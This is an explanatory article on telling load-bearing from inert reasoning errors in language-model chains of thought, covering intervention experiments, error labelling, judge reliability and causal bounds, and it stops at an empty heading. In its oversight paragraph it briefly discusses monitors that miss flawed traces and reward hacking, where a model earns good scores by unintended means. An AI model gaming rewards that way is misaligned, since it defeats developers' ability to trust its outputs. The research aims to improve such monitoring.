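# Telling load-bearing reasoning errors apart from inert ones in model chains of thought

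## Reasoning traces, errors and final answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before it answers a hard question, it usually writes out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought. This working is also called a reasoning trace, or trace, and each sentence or line of calculation in it is a step.

Some mistakes in a reasoning trace cause a wrong answer and others have no effect, though the two kinds can look identical in the text. A wrong step is a load-bearing error if correcting it, while keeping the text before it the same, would materially lower the chance of a wrong final answer, and an inert error if correcting it would leave that chance practically unchanged.

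Suppose a model is asked how much a shop takes in if it packs 3 boxes of 4 pens, adds 6 loose pens and sells each pen for $2. The correct working is 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 + 6 = 18, then 18 × $2 = $36. If the model writes "3 × 4 = 14" and continues from that number, it gets 20 pens and an answer of $40. Correcting the 14 to 12 would very likely change the model's answer to $36, in which case the error was load-bearing.

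### How a model writes a trace

A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the randomness, the same question can lead to different traces and answers. An error therefore changes the probability of a wrong answer but seldom determines the answer by itself.

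The model computes the probabilities from the text through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and each position in the text has its own set at every layer. Attention carries information from one position to another. For each position, the model calculates a weight for every earlier position, but not for later ones, and mixes in the earlier positions' information in proportion to those weights.

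The final answer can depend both on the trace and directly on the question. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call this "full connection" and point out that a model may in practice use only some of the available routes. When the model in the pen example writes its total, it can draw on the "14" in its own first line or on "3 boxes of 4" in the question, which is still in its context. The architecture doesn't force it to use one rather than the other, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one it used.

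### Why counting errors does not show what they caused

Traces that end in a wrong answer contain more errors than those that end in a right one, often far more, so they are an obvious place to look for the harmful errors. *OmniOPSD* (2026), a paper on a model that recognises emotions, reports that an AI judge rated 94.1% of steps as correct when the final prediction was right and only 35.3% when it was wrong. But part of that gap may come from the judge. Its ratings followed the final prediction closely, and it rejected every step in 39% of the wrong responses.

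Even if every error were marked correctly, finding more errors in failed traces would not show that they caused the failures, because hard questions produce more errors and more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, with errors in 10% of its traces and wrong answers in 10%, and 100 hard questions, where both figures are 60%. If errors and wrong answers are unrelated within each group, 37 of the 70 failed traces contain an error (53%), compared with 33 of the 130 successful ones (25%). Errors are then about twice as common in failed traces, even though they caused none of the failures.

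In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to work out 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got the first two steps right 80% and 98% of the time but the third only 42% of the time, and it failed mostly when one of x and y was large and the other small. The researchers also trained a classifier to estimate, after each step, the chance that the final answer would be right. The average estimate was 0.24 after every step, so it did not reflect the drop in accuracy at step three, apparently because x and y alone were enough to predict failure.

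In a second experiment by Ton and colleagues, the same kind of classifier gave correct steps low scores because they appeared alongside wrong ones. The researchers built a set of school word problems in which every multiplication was wrong, every subtraction was right, and both operations appeared in all the failed traces and none of the successful ones. The classifier gave multiplication steps a score of 0.024 and subtraction steps 0.013, against 0.46 for addition.

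An intervention avoids this problem. The experimenter takes one trace, keeps the question and all the text up to the error, and changes "3 × 4 = 14" to "3 × 4 = 12". The model then writes many continuations from that point, each ending in a final answer, and as many again with the error left in. The experimenter compares how often the two sets end in a wrong answer. Both sets share the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain a difference between them. The error matters a great deal if 90 of 100 continuations from "14" end wrong and only 5 of 100 from "12" do, but it hardly matters if the counts are 90 and 88.

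How much the final answer depends on the reasoning trace can vary by task, even for a single model. When Bao and colleagues put random digits into the traces of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, its accuracy fell from 74% to 2% on school word problems but only from 78% to 76% on long additions. This kind of intervention measures the size of an effect. Mediation analysis examines whether the effect passes through the later text or takes some more direct route.

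### Ways an error can fail to matter

The pen example has room for at least five kinds of inert error.

- No later step uses it. The trace remarks that the 6 loose pens would fill 2 more boxes, which is false, and then goes on to 12 + 6 = 18 and $36 as if nothing had happened.
- It leaves the value unchanged. "4 boxes of 3 pens" gets the shop wrong, but 4 × 3 is also 12.
- The trace corrects it in words. After "3 × 4 = 14" comes "no, that should be 12", and the rest of the working uses 12.
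- The trace silently overrides it. The line "3 × 4 = 14" stands, and the next line reads "12 + 6 = 18". Perhaps the model went back to the numbers in the question, but it wrote nothing about doing so.
- The answer would have been wrong anyway. Suppose the trace has already declared that the loose pens are not for sale. With 14 boxed pens the answer is $28, and with 12 it is $24. The correction changes the answer without making it right.

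The last case means that failed traces contain inert errors too, and that an error can change which wrong answer the model gives when the answer would have been wrong anyway.

A right answer also does not prove that an error was inert. In ten runs, a model might override "14" once and reach $36, but carry it through to $40 the other nine times. The trace that ends at $36 still contains a load-bearing error, because the definition concerns the chance of a wrong answer and one run is only one sample.

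Several of these cases occur in unaltered traces. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists and AI models marked the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. In 24 solutions, the final answer was right but the working contained an error.

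The model made eight of those errors in an exploratory branch or corrected them before the conclusion. In one case, it gave a rank as 1 and calculated it correctly several steps later. Seven were side claims, such as a wrong description of a wave's phase in a problem that asked only for its amplitude. Another seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the result. In one of these, a wrong factor appeared in two places and cancelled out.

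Yeadon and colleagues do call the remaining two load-bearing. In one, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin moves one of its resonance frequencies up or down. It argued that the *amplitude* decreases and answered "down", which happens to be right for the frequency as well. "Load-bearing" here describes a step that the written argument needs, which a reader can judge without rerunning any model. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses the term in much the same way, in a rubric that two AI judges applied in grading 239 correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. Under the causal definition, by contrast, the violin error may well be inert even though the argument needs it, since a model that reasoned correctly about the frequency would also answer "down".

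### How often right answers follow flawed steps

In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) came with an error in the working. Those same 24 make up 22% of the 107 solutions with an error. Published figures give one of these rates or the other.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for right answers that models had reached by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. On difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers came from shortcuts, depending on the model. The share was not always lower for newer models. Among models from 2025, it was 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which the researchers included as a deliberately weak comparison, and 19.0% for GPT-5.2. Among models from 2026, it was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi K3.

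The highest figure comes from reading tasks. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators check each step of a trace against the passages the model had to reason from. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. But the researchers picked test traces on which AI judges had disagreed, because those were hard to assess, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary traces.

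At the other extreme, Ton and colleagues found a right answer after a wrong intermediate step in 1.2% of their arithmetic samples. That result is now of historical interest, since it describes one small model from 2024 on one three-line sum. The 1.2% is also a share of all samples, including failures.

The rates differ partly because the tasks do. In 3x + 2y, the last line uses both earlier ones and the answer must be exactly right, so an error is likely to carry through to the answer. A question with two possible answers, like the one about the violin, can much more often be answered correctly despite an error. Difficulty matters as well. Ren and colleagues flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. But difficulty doesn't explain all of the variation, because PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, had one of the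 lowest rates, at 16%. The researchers suspect the format of the answers, since a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. They offer this as a pattern and have not tested whether it is a cause.

The remaining differences in flaw counts come from how each study defines a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements, and let a plausible claim pass even if the trace doesn't prove it. Ren and colleagues can count a solution as flawed even when every line in it is true. In one of their examples, which asks for six consecutive primes with a given product, the model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes. The researchers marked this down because it sidestepped the number theory the problem was meant to test. Pham and colleagues count a true statement as a flaw if the passages do not support it. An audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) treats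 skipped steps and random guesses as flaws. Such choices can change the total considerably. In the human-annotated olympiad solutions of *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), logical fallacies and guessing together made up most of the flaws.

Measured error rates also depend on who marks the traces. In the physics study, the human and AI annotator groups agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time. AI judges can be much worse than that suggests. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of correct mathematical solutions and left the final answer alone. Three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, against 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. With judges this lenient, a low rate of flawed successes is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

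None of these rates measures the share of errors that are inert, because they leave out inert errors in failed traces and include load-bearing errors that the model happened to recover from.

### Who needs the distinction

People who debug models need to tell load-bearing errors from inert ones, because repairing an inert error won't stop the failure from recurring. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they review traces sometimes or often. Several could not connect premises to conclusions once a trace began to branch or correct itself. The researchers built a tool that flags suspect steps and draws lines from each step to the later ones that rely on it. These lines show where an error could have spread, but a developer still has to find out whether it did.

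Flawed steps matter more in training, because developers often train one model on traces from another. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that such steps can pass into the new model, and into datasets annotated using generated traces. A filter that keeps every trace with a right answer keeps the flawed steps too. Blaming every step in a failed trace is no better, because some steps, like the earlier subtractions, did not cause the failure.

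In oversight, a second AI model, the monitor, reads traces for signs of trouble. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight monitors with and without access to the correct answer. Access raised the flagging rate by 30 percentage points on wrong-answer traces, but brought no detectable gain on right-answer traces with an error in the working (a change of −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3). The latter traces most resemble reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend and the output looks fine. But a monitor that flagged every false statement would not be much use either, because in 22 of the 24 right-answer traces with an error, the argument for the answer did not depend on the false step.

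## Marking the error and choosing its replacement

Before an experimenter can rerun a model from a corrected step, someone has to find the wrong step and decide what to write in its place. Both are obvious in the pen example, but usually not in a trace of several hundred steps. A bad choice can make an inert error look load-bearing, or the reverse.

### Cutting the trace into steps

Researchers disagree about what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, lists four ways to split a trace: into tokens or sentences, at paragraph breaks, at markers the model writes or points where its uncertainty changes, and at boundaries chosen by a model asked to split the trace. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers split at every blank line. This is easy, but a blank line can fall in the middle of a derivation, a piece of code or a list of cases.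 *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

Dividing a trace into smaller steps makes each step more likely to contain a single kind of thinking, but leaves more steps to check. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that 82.2% of segments between blank lines contain a single kind. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of at blank lines raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0%, and raised the average number of segments per trace from 112 to 182. Chen and colleagues, who treat each sentence as a step, first set aside sentences that cannot contain an error because they make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".

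When automatic cutting goes wrong, it tends to leave steps too long. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares a rule that cuts at typical opening words, such as "now", with cuts made by GPT-5 Mini. Over 545 traces, 91.5% of the rule's steps matched GPT-5 Mini's, 8.4% were too long and almost none were too short. The rule in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) merges any piece shorter than 12 words with the step before it, which would turn the three lines of the pen example into one step.

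Long steps are hard to correct. If a step reads "3 × 4 = 14, and 14 + 6 = 20", changing only the first 14 leaves the model to continue from the wrong 20, but correcting the whole step also does the addition for the model. The step should therefore end immediately after the first wrong value. The rest of the trace can be divided more coarsely, since the experiment needs exact boundaries only around the error.

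### Originating and inherited errors

One wrong number usually makes several lines wrong. The line "3 × 4 = 14" is an originating error, because the mistake enters the trace there. The next two lines, "14 + 6 = 20" and "20 × $2 = $40", contain inherited errors. Their arithmetic is right, but they give false totals for the shop because they start from a wrong number.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling the two types "native" and "accumulation" errors. Its method lists the earlier steps that a given step relies on, checks whether the step is sound in itself, and then checks whether those earlier steps are correct. Chen and colleagues use a language model to link steps in this way in their diagnostic tool, and cite a recall of 90% for the technique. At that rate, one link in ten is missing,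 and a step that inherits an error through a missing link can pass as correct.

An experimenter should intervene on the originating error, because an inherited error can't be corrected cleanly on its own. If "3 × 4 = 14" stays in the text, changing the next line to "12 + 6 = 18" contradicts it, and changing the next line to "14 + 6 = 18" makes the arithmetic wrong.

Annotators who label every step need a rule for steps that repeat or build on an earlier mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as correct if it only restates the mistake and as incorrect if it uses the mistake to reach a new conclusion. The incorrect step gets the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a trace wrongly reports a dog's bark and later picks an answer because of it, both steps count as errors about what is in the recording.

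In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by labelling prefixes, meaning the question plus all steps up to a given point. They argue that once an error has occurred, the correctness of a later step on its own is ill-defined. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so every longer prefix is wrong too. This identifies the first error, but the label stays wrong even if the model later corrects itself, for example by writing "no, that should be 12". Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis for simplicity.

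Another option is to discard every step after the first wrong one. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, where they trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from a map of the computation inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In one of their examples, the model had to evaluate an expression of the form "not (A or B)", where A is false and B is true. It dropped a pair of brackets and went on to evaluate "(not A) or B", which is true, whereas the original is false. The later steps evaluate the new expression correctly, and the researchers saw no unambiguous way to label them.

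This is a reasonable choice for training a classifier. It also suits experiments, because the kept text ends in the right place for a model to write new continuations. But readers would need the discarded text to see whether, in the original run, the model corrected the error, silently overrode it, built on it or made a second, unrelated error.

### Labels that already contain a verdict

The label "first error" marks the earliest step that is false or does not follow, regardless of what happens afterwards. Two other labels in recent work also depend on the step's consequences.

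*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a model finds and repairs the mistake in its own failed solution. The prompt instructs the model to find the first "critical error", defined as a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that no later step corrects or disputes. The model checks both conditions by reading the failed solution alongside a correct one.

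An error can pass both checks and still be inert. If the trace has already ruled out selling the loose pens, the answer is wrong with or without the 14, even though the trace builds on the 14 and never retracts it. The second check can also make a load-bearing error look inert, if the reader happens to see one of the rare runs in which the model retracts it.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where a 1.5-billion-parameter model goes wrong on competition mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labeled the segments, with human checks. The paper calls a segment invalid if it "introduces an error that prevents reaching the correct final answer", but elsewhere bases the label on whether the segment is logically valid given the problem and the preceding text. These definitions can conflict. For example, the false remark that 6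 loose pens would fill 2 more boxes is logically invalid, but it doesn't prevent the model from reaching the correct answer.

The word "introduces" also affects how many errors are counted. Zhu and colleagues found exactly one invalid segment in 43.5% of trajectories, even though failed traces typically continued at length after the error. This is consistent with a label that excludes inherited errors. *AudioProcessBench* would count many of the same later steps as wrong, so error counts from the two papers are not comparable.

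*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis projects, relies on a similar guess. Its label "Cascade Error" applies to a task that went wrong only because it used a faulty earlier result. The annotator must judge that the answer would likely have been right, or nearly so, with that result corrected. An intervention would test this by correcting the result and rerunning the task, but no one does that here.

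Such labels may often be right, and they take much less work than experiments, but they are a poor starting point for an experiment. An experimenter who tests only errors that a reader has judged fatal learns little about errors in general from the share that turn out to be load-bearing, because the reader has removed the ones that looked harmless.

Some methods label a step by running many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. As Jia and colleagues point out, this count depends on what comes after the step and does not show whether the step itself is correct. The correct line "14 + 6 = 20" would get a low score if the 14 came from an earlier error. It is safer to decide whether a step is wrong by reading or calculation, and whether it matters by rerunning the model.

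### How reliably model judges mark errors

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers often have another model do it. The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues found that judges rarely noticed a changed number in mid-solution, and it also shows what the judges were responding to. It tested CoT-Pass@k, a score that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. The researchers took 720 correct solutions that two small Qwen3.5 models gave to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. Three judges assessed every version three times, with the majority deciding. The table gives the share of solutions each judge accepted in four of the five versions.

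| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer's value changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

In the remaining version, the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, which lowered acceptance by 8, 6 and 3 points. The bottom two rows are the most informative. Spreading the wrong value through the whole solution damages more of the reasoning than changing only the last number, yet two of the judges accepted it more often. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill, the judge the score was designed for, did not show that pattern and accepted most wrong answers.

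The audit has limits as evidence about marking. Its judges approved or rejected whole solutions and were not asked to point to a step, which is probably harder. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mittal and Arike in which judges could tell that a solution contained an error far more reliably than they could tell where it was. The audit also did not include a manual check of whether each changed number fed into later steps, so some edits may have been slips in a side calculation.

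Judges do better when the inserted error is larger. *C2-Faith* (2026) starts from mathematics solutions in which humans had approved every step, and replaces one step with a plausible but illogical rewrite. All three judges caught 79.8% of the changes. A whole illogical step is easier to spot than a number that is off by one or two, which may explain much of the difference from the audit.

*LSR-Ben* (2026) compares two kinds of judge, general language models and process reward models, the latter trained specifically to score steps. On logical and scientific problems, the language models tended to report errors that weren't there, while the process reward models tended to miss real ones.

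Human labels are also imperfect. Four of the researchers on Zhao and colleagues' study annotated about 700 steps of logic and arithmetic. They agreed with one another on 87.3% of the steps, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 84.1%. These percentages overstate how reliable both are, because most steps are correct and two annotators who approve nearly everything will agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 between humans and 0.26 between humans and the judge, although kappa can understate agreement when one label is this rare. Most of the disagreements were about steps after a first error.

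An error that the judge misses never gets tested, and subtle errors are the most likely to be missed. If the judge flags a correct step, the experimenter will "correct" it and introduce a new error into the trace. A sensible procedure is to have several judges flag any step they suspect, then confirm each flag by calculation or by hand before changing anything.

### What to put in the error's place

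A load-bearing error is defined by comparing the wrong step with its correction. Experimenters also delete steps, reword them or have the model write them again, and each comparison tests something different.

A minimal correction changes only the error, such as replacing "3 × 4 = 14" with "3 × 4 = 12". It shows how much harm the wrong value does. The less the correction adds, the more confident the experimenter can be that any improvement comes from removing the error. Planning errors are harder to correct minimally because several sentences could fix them, and the results may depend on which one the experimenter picks.

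Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how a correction can do more than remove an error. They took 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts. With the critical error left in place, 0.0713% of continuations reached the right answer. With a replacement step written by the model itself, 1.56% did, about 22 times as many. But the prompt for writing that step had included a reference solution and told the model to sketch the next steps. When the model wrote replacements without the reference solution, the success rate was only 0.171%.

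One of their sample replacements shows the problem. The task is to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of length 2025 in a certain kind of infinite sequence, and the error was the claim that this number could not be finite. A minimal correction would only deny that claim, but the replacement also names a sequence with exactly k + 1 distinct blocks of length k. For k = 2025, that is 2026, the correct answer.

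The word "critical" can mislead, because even with this help more than 98% of continuations ended wrong. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose problems that the model could hardly ever solve, so repairing one step was unlikely to be enough on most of them.

A fresh sample drops the wrong step and lets the model write it again. In the pen example, the model continues from the question, and may write 12 or repeat the 14. The comparison shows whether this particular error was bad luck or something the model does regularly. Take the earlier failure rates of 90% after "14" and 5% after "12", and suppose the model writes "14" again with probability *p* and "12" otherwise. The failure rate from a fresh sample is then

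90*p* + 5(1 − *p*) percent,

and its distance from the original 90% is 85(1 − *p*) points. If the model repeats the error 88% of the time, the difference is only about 10 points, although correcting the error is worth 85. A habitual error can therefore look almost inert in this comparison. Yang and colleagues' data fit that pattern: fresh samples from just before the error succeeded 0.0726% of the time, practically the same as with the error left in.

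Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from just before the error, and in more than 20% of failed traces, at least one reached the right answer. The model could therefore still have solved those problems from that point, but how much the error lowered its chances is unknown because they did not report how often continuations from after the error succeeded. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts from either point could pass this test even if the error had no effect.

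Deleting an error differs from resampling it only if the later text stays. If the experimenter deletes "3 × 4 = 14" and everything after it, the model writes that step again, which is a fresh sample. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* removes one step from a trace, adds a note that a step is missing, and asks for the final answer based only on the remaining reasoning. This measures whether the step still contributes anything when the other steps are present. In the pen example it probably would not, because "14 + 6 = 20" already contains the wrong number, so the answer would stay at $40 and the line that caused the failure would look dispensable.

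A paraphrase such as "three boxes of four make 14 pens" keeps the error but changes the wording. It serves as a control for the small disturbance that any edit to a trace may cause. If rewording alone changes the failure rate by 10 points, a 10-point improvement after a correction is no evidence that the wrong value mattered. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a comparable design for whole traces. Its seven interventions include harmless ones, such as rephrasing the reasoning, and damaging ones, such as adding a wrong step. In each case, the model that wrote the trace continues it.

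Whichever replacement the experimenter uses, it should be one that the model could plausibly have written at that point, known as an on-policy replacement.

### Checking replacements by value

Someone has to sort the hundreds of fresh samples into those that repeat the error and those that avoid it. A common way to compare sentences is by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Sentences with similar embeddings are treated as saying the same thing, which is risky for calculations. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. It did not test reasoning traces, but "3 × 4 = 14" and "3 × 4 = 12" differ by a single digit, and their embeddings may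 well be similar enough for them to count as the same step. The wrong line may even score as closer to "3 × 4 = 12" than the correct paraphrase "there are a dozen boxed pens" does.

Comparing values avoids this. For the pen example, a program can extract the number of boxed pens from each sample and sort the samples into 12, 14 and anything else. The third group is separate because a sample with 16 has replaced one error with another. Paraphrases need the same check, since a model asked to reword "3 × 4 = 14" may correct the 14 to 12.

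Zhao and colleagues used a more general version to label their steps. After each step, they had the model write out what was left of the expression, so that (3 + 5) × 2 became 8 × 2, and a program checked that the value had not changed. They acknowledge that a wrong step sometimes leaves the value unchanged. For example, "4 boxes of 3 pens" would pass because it still gives 12. A reader must therefore also check the steps when the error lies in what a number stands for.

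## Rerunning the model from the error

Once the experimenter has marked the error and chosen a correction, the test itself is short:

1. Keep the question and all the text before the error exactly as they are.
2. Add the wrong step and have the model write many continuations, each ending in a final answer.
3. Return to the same point, add the correction instead, and have the model write as many again.
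4. Grade the answers and compare how often each set is wrong.

The difference between the two rates is the error's total effect:

total effect = P(wrong answer | earlier text, error) − P(wrong answer | earlier text, correction)

Suppose that in the pen example, 80 of 100 continuations end in a wrong answer after "3 × 4 = 14", and 30 of 100 do after "3 × 4 = 12" because the model sometimes leaves out the loose pens. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Another 200 continuations would give slightly different counts, so the estimate needs an interval. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 0.061. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.38 to 0.62, so this error is clearly load-bearing.

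The recorded trace should not count as one of the 100, because the experimenter picked it for having failed. The sampling settings should match those of the original run. Some continuations will reach the length limit without giving an answer, and the experimenter has to treat these the same way in both sets.

Turning off the randomness and comparing one continuation from each version can miss an error's effect, because the model's single most likely continuation can be right even when 40% of its ordinary ones are wrong. Even at the least random setting, models running on shared servers can give different outputs, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*.

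Repeated continuations also reveal differences between solutions that all reached the right answer in the original run. *FoE* (2026) cut off such solutions and had the model continue them many times. Continuations from the first solution in a trace went wrong less than 1% of the time, while those from alternative solutions later in the same trace went wrong substantially more often.

### Showing that an error is inert

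An error is inert if its effect is close to zero, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that. Suppose an experimenter runs only 10 continuations from each version, and 4 end in a wrong answer after the error and 3 after the correction. The difference is 0.10, with a rough 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.52, which is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the 0.50 above.

A better approach is to decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as practically nothing, and to call the error inert only if the whole interval lies inside that margin. This takes many more continuations. For an interval of ±*w*, each version needs about

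*n* = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / *w*²

continuations, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the rates of wrong answers after the error and after the correction. If both rates are near 0.3 and *w* is 0.05, *n* is about 650. Halving the interval to ±0.025 takes four times as many, or about 2,600. Rates close to 0 or 1 are cheaper to measure: about 150 continuations per version are enough for ±0.05 when both rates are near 0.05.

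The margin has to be wider than the interval. An interval of ±0.05 fits inside a margin of ±0.05 only if the observed difference is exactly zero. With a margin of ±0.10, an observed difference of up to 0.05 passes, and an error with no effect will pass about 95% of the time. Some errors will have an interval that crosses the edge of the margin, and these should be reported as "unresolved".

Large effects are much easier to establish. If the rates are 0.8 and 0.3, 20 continuations per version give an interval of about ±0.27 around the difference of 0.50, which rules out zero. An experimenter who can run only a few continuations will therefore find the errors with the largest effects but can't show that the others are inert.

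### From the average to one trace

The total effect is an average over possible continuations, but a developer looking at a failed trace may want to know whether that particular run would have come out right without the error. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies a quantity that fits this question, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. Here the cause is the error and the outcome is a wrong answer.

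No experiment can measure this directly, because each run contains either the error or the correction, but the two rates limit what it can be. If the randomness in sampling is fixed beforehand for 100 runs, each run has a definite result with the error and a definite result with the correction. Suppose 80 runs end wrong with the error and 30 end wrong with the correction. At most 30 runs can end wrong either way, because those runs belong to both groups. At least 10 must, because 80 and 30 add up to 110 and there are only 100 runs. The table shows the two extremes.

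| Kind of run | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong either way | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong only with the error | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong only with the correction | 0 | 20 |
| Right either way | 20 | 0 |

The developer's trace is one of the 80 that end wrong with the error, and between 50 and 70 of those would have ended right with the correction. The probability of necessity is therefore between 50/80 = 0.625 and 70/80 = 0.875. In general,

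max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁.

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. More continuations would make the estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 more precise but would not close the gap between 0.625 and 0.875. With only 100 continuations per version, the bounds are also uncertain, and the lower one has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.73.

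The formula applies when the presence of the cause is unrelated to how the run would otherwise have gone. The experimenter guarantees this by setting the step. In medicine, adding records of what people chose to do can tighten the bounds, but adding ordinary runs of a language model doesn't. From a fixed point in the text, the model samples each token with fresh randomness, so runs in which it wrote "14" itself behave just like runs in which someone typed it.

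Suppose we also assume monotonicity, meaning that no run would end right with the error and wrong with the correction. Then only the first column of the table remains, and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.625. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, assumed monotonicity when they compared models' answers with the true causal structure of simple arithmetic problems. The assumption is safe in their example about divisibility by 3 and by 6, because making a number divisible by 3 can never stop it from being divisible by 6. It may not hold for a reasoning trace, where an obviously wrong "14" might lead the model to recheck everything and find that it had also forgotten the loose pens.

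The lower bound holds without this assumption and is often sufficient. Tian and Pearl note that courts have accepted a doubled risk as proof that an exposure more probably than not caused a disease. Here the error makes a wrong answer about 2.7 times as likely.

Researchers can sometimes tighten bounds like these by computing them within groups and averaging the results. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients in which this lowered the upper bound on a closely related probability from 0.237 to 0.168. This is a good reason to compute bounds for each trace before averaging over a collection. Within a single trace, though, the question and the earlier text are already fixed, so the runs can be grouped only by the sampler's randomness.

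Two papers work with that randomness. A common way to sample a token is to add a random number to each candidate's log probability and take the candidate with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the same random numbers after changing the text, so the new version keeps the original token unless the change made another token relatively more likely. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers random numbers that could have produced an existing text, then uses them to generate the alternative version.

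This gives a definite answer for a single trace, but the answer depends on the sampling rule. Another rule could leave every token's probability, and therefore the total effect, unchanged, but pair the two versions of each run differently and so give a different probability of necessity within the bounds. The pairing also becomes arbitrary once the two texts differ in length, because the random number used to sample a digit in one may be used to sample a comma in the other.

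### Necessity and sufficiency of correct steps

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same theory to successful traces, to shorten them by removing steps that the answer doesn't need. They scored each step by the probability that the trace gives the right answer with that step and a wrong answer with a replacement.

That is a joint probability over two versions of a run, so the data generally only bound it. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the original trace always leads to the right answer, which makes the score one minus the probability of a right answer after the replacement. The same shortcut exists for errors. If all 100 continuations from "14" ended wrong and 30 of 100 from "12" did, the two bounds on the probability of necessity would meet at 0.70. But the assumption is easier to satisfy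 in the researchers' setting, where the model keeps the whole original trace and only has to write the answer.

For each step, a model writes an alternative and continues from it several times, and a second model scores the results. Steps that fall below a threshold are removed. In one setup, the average trace on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, shrank from 743 tokens to 201, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%.

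An error in a low-scoring step can still be harmful. Yu and colleagues define necessity by replacing the original step with an *incorrect* one, but their procedure only requires the alternative to differ in meaning. If the alternative is another correct route to the answer, the original step scores low, even though a mistake in it might ruin the trace. The second model also judges whether the new reasoning is coherent, so the score reflects more than the rate of wrong answers.

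### Measuring every sentence in a trace

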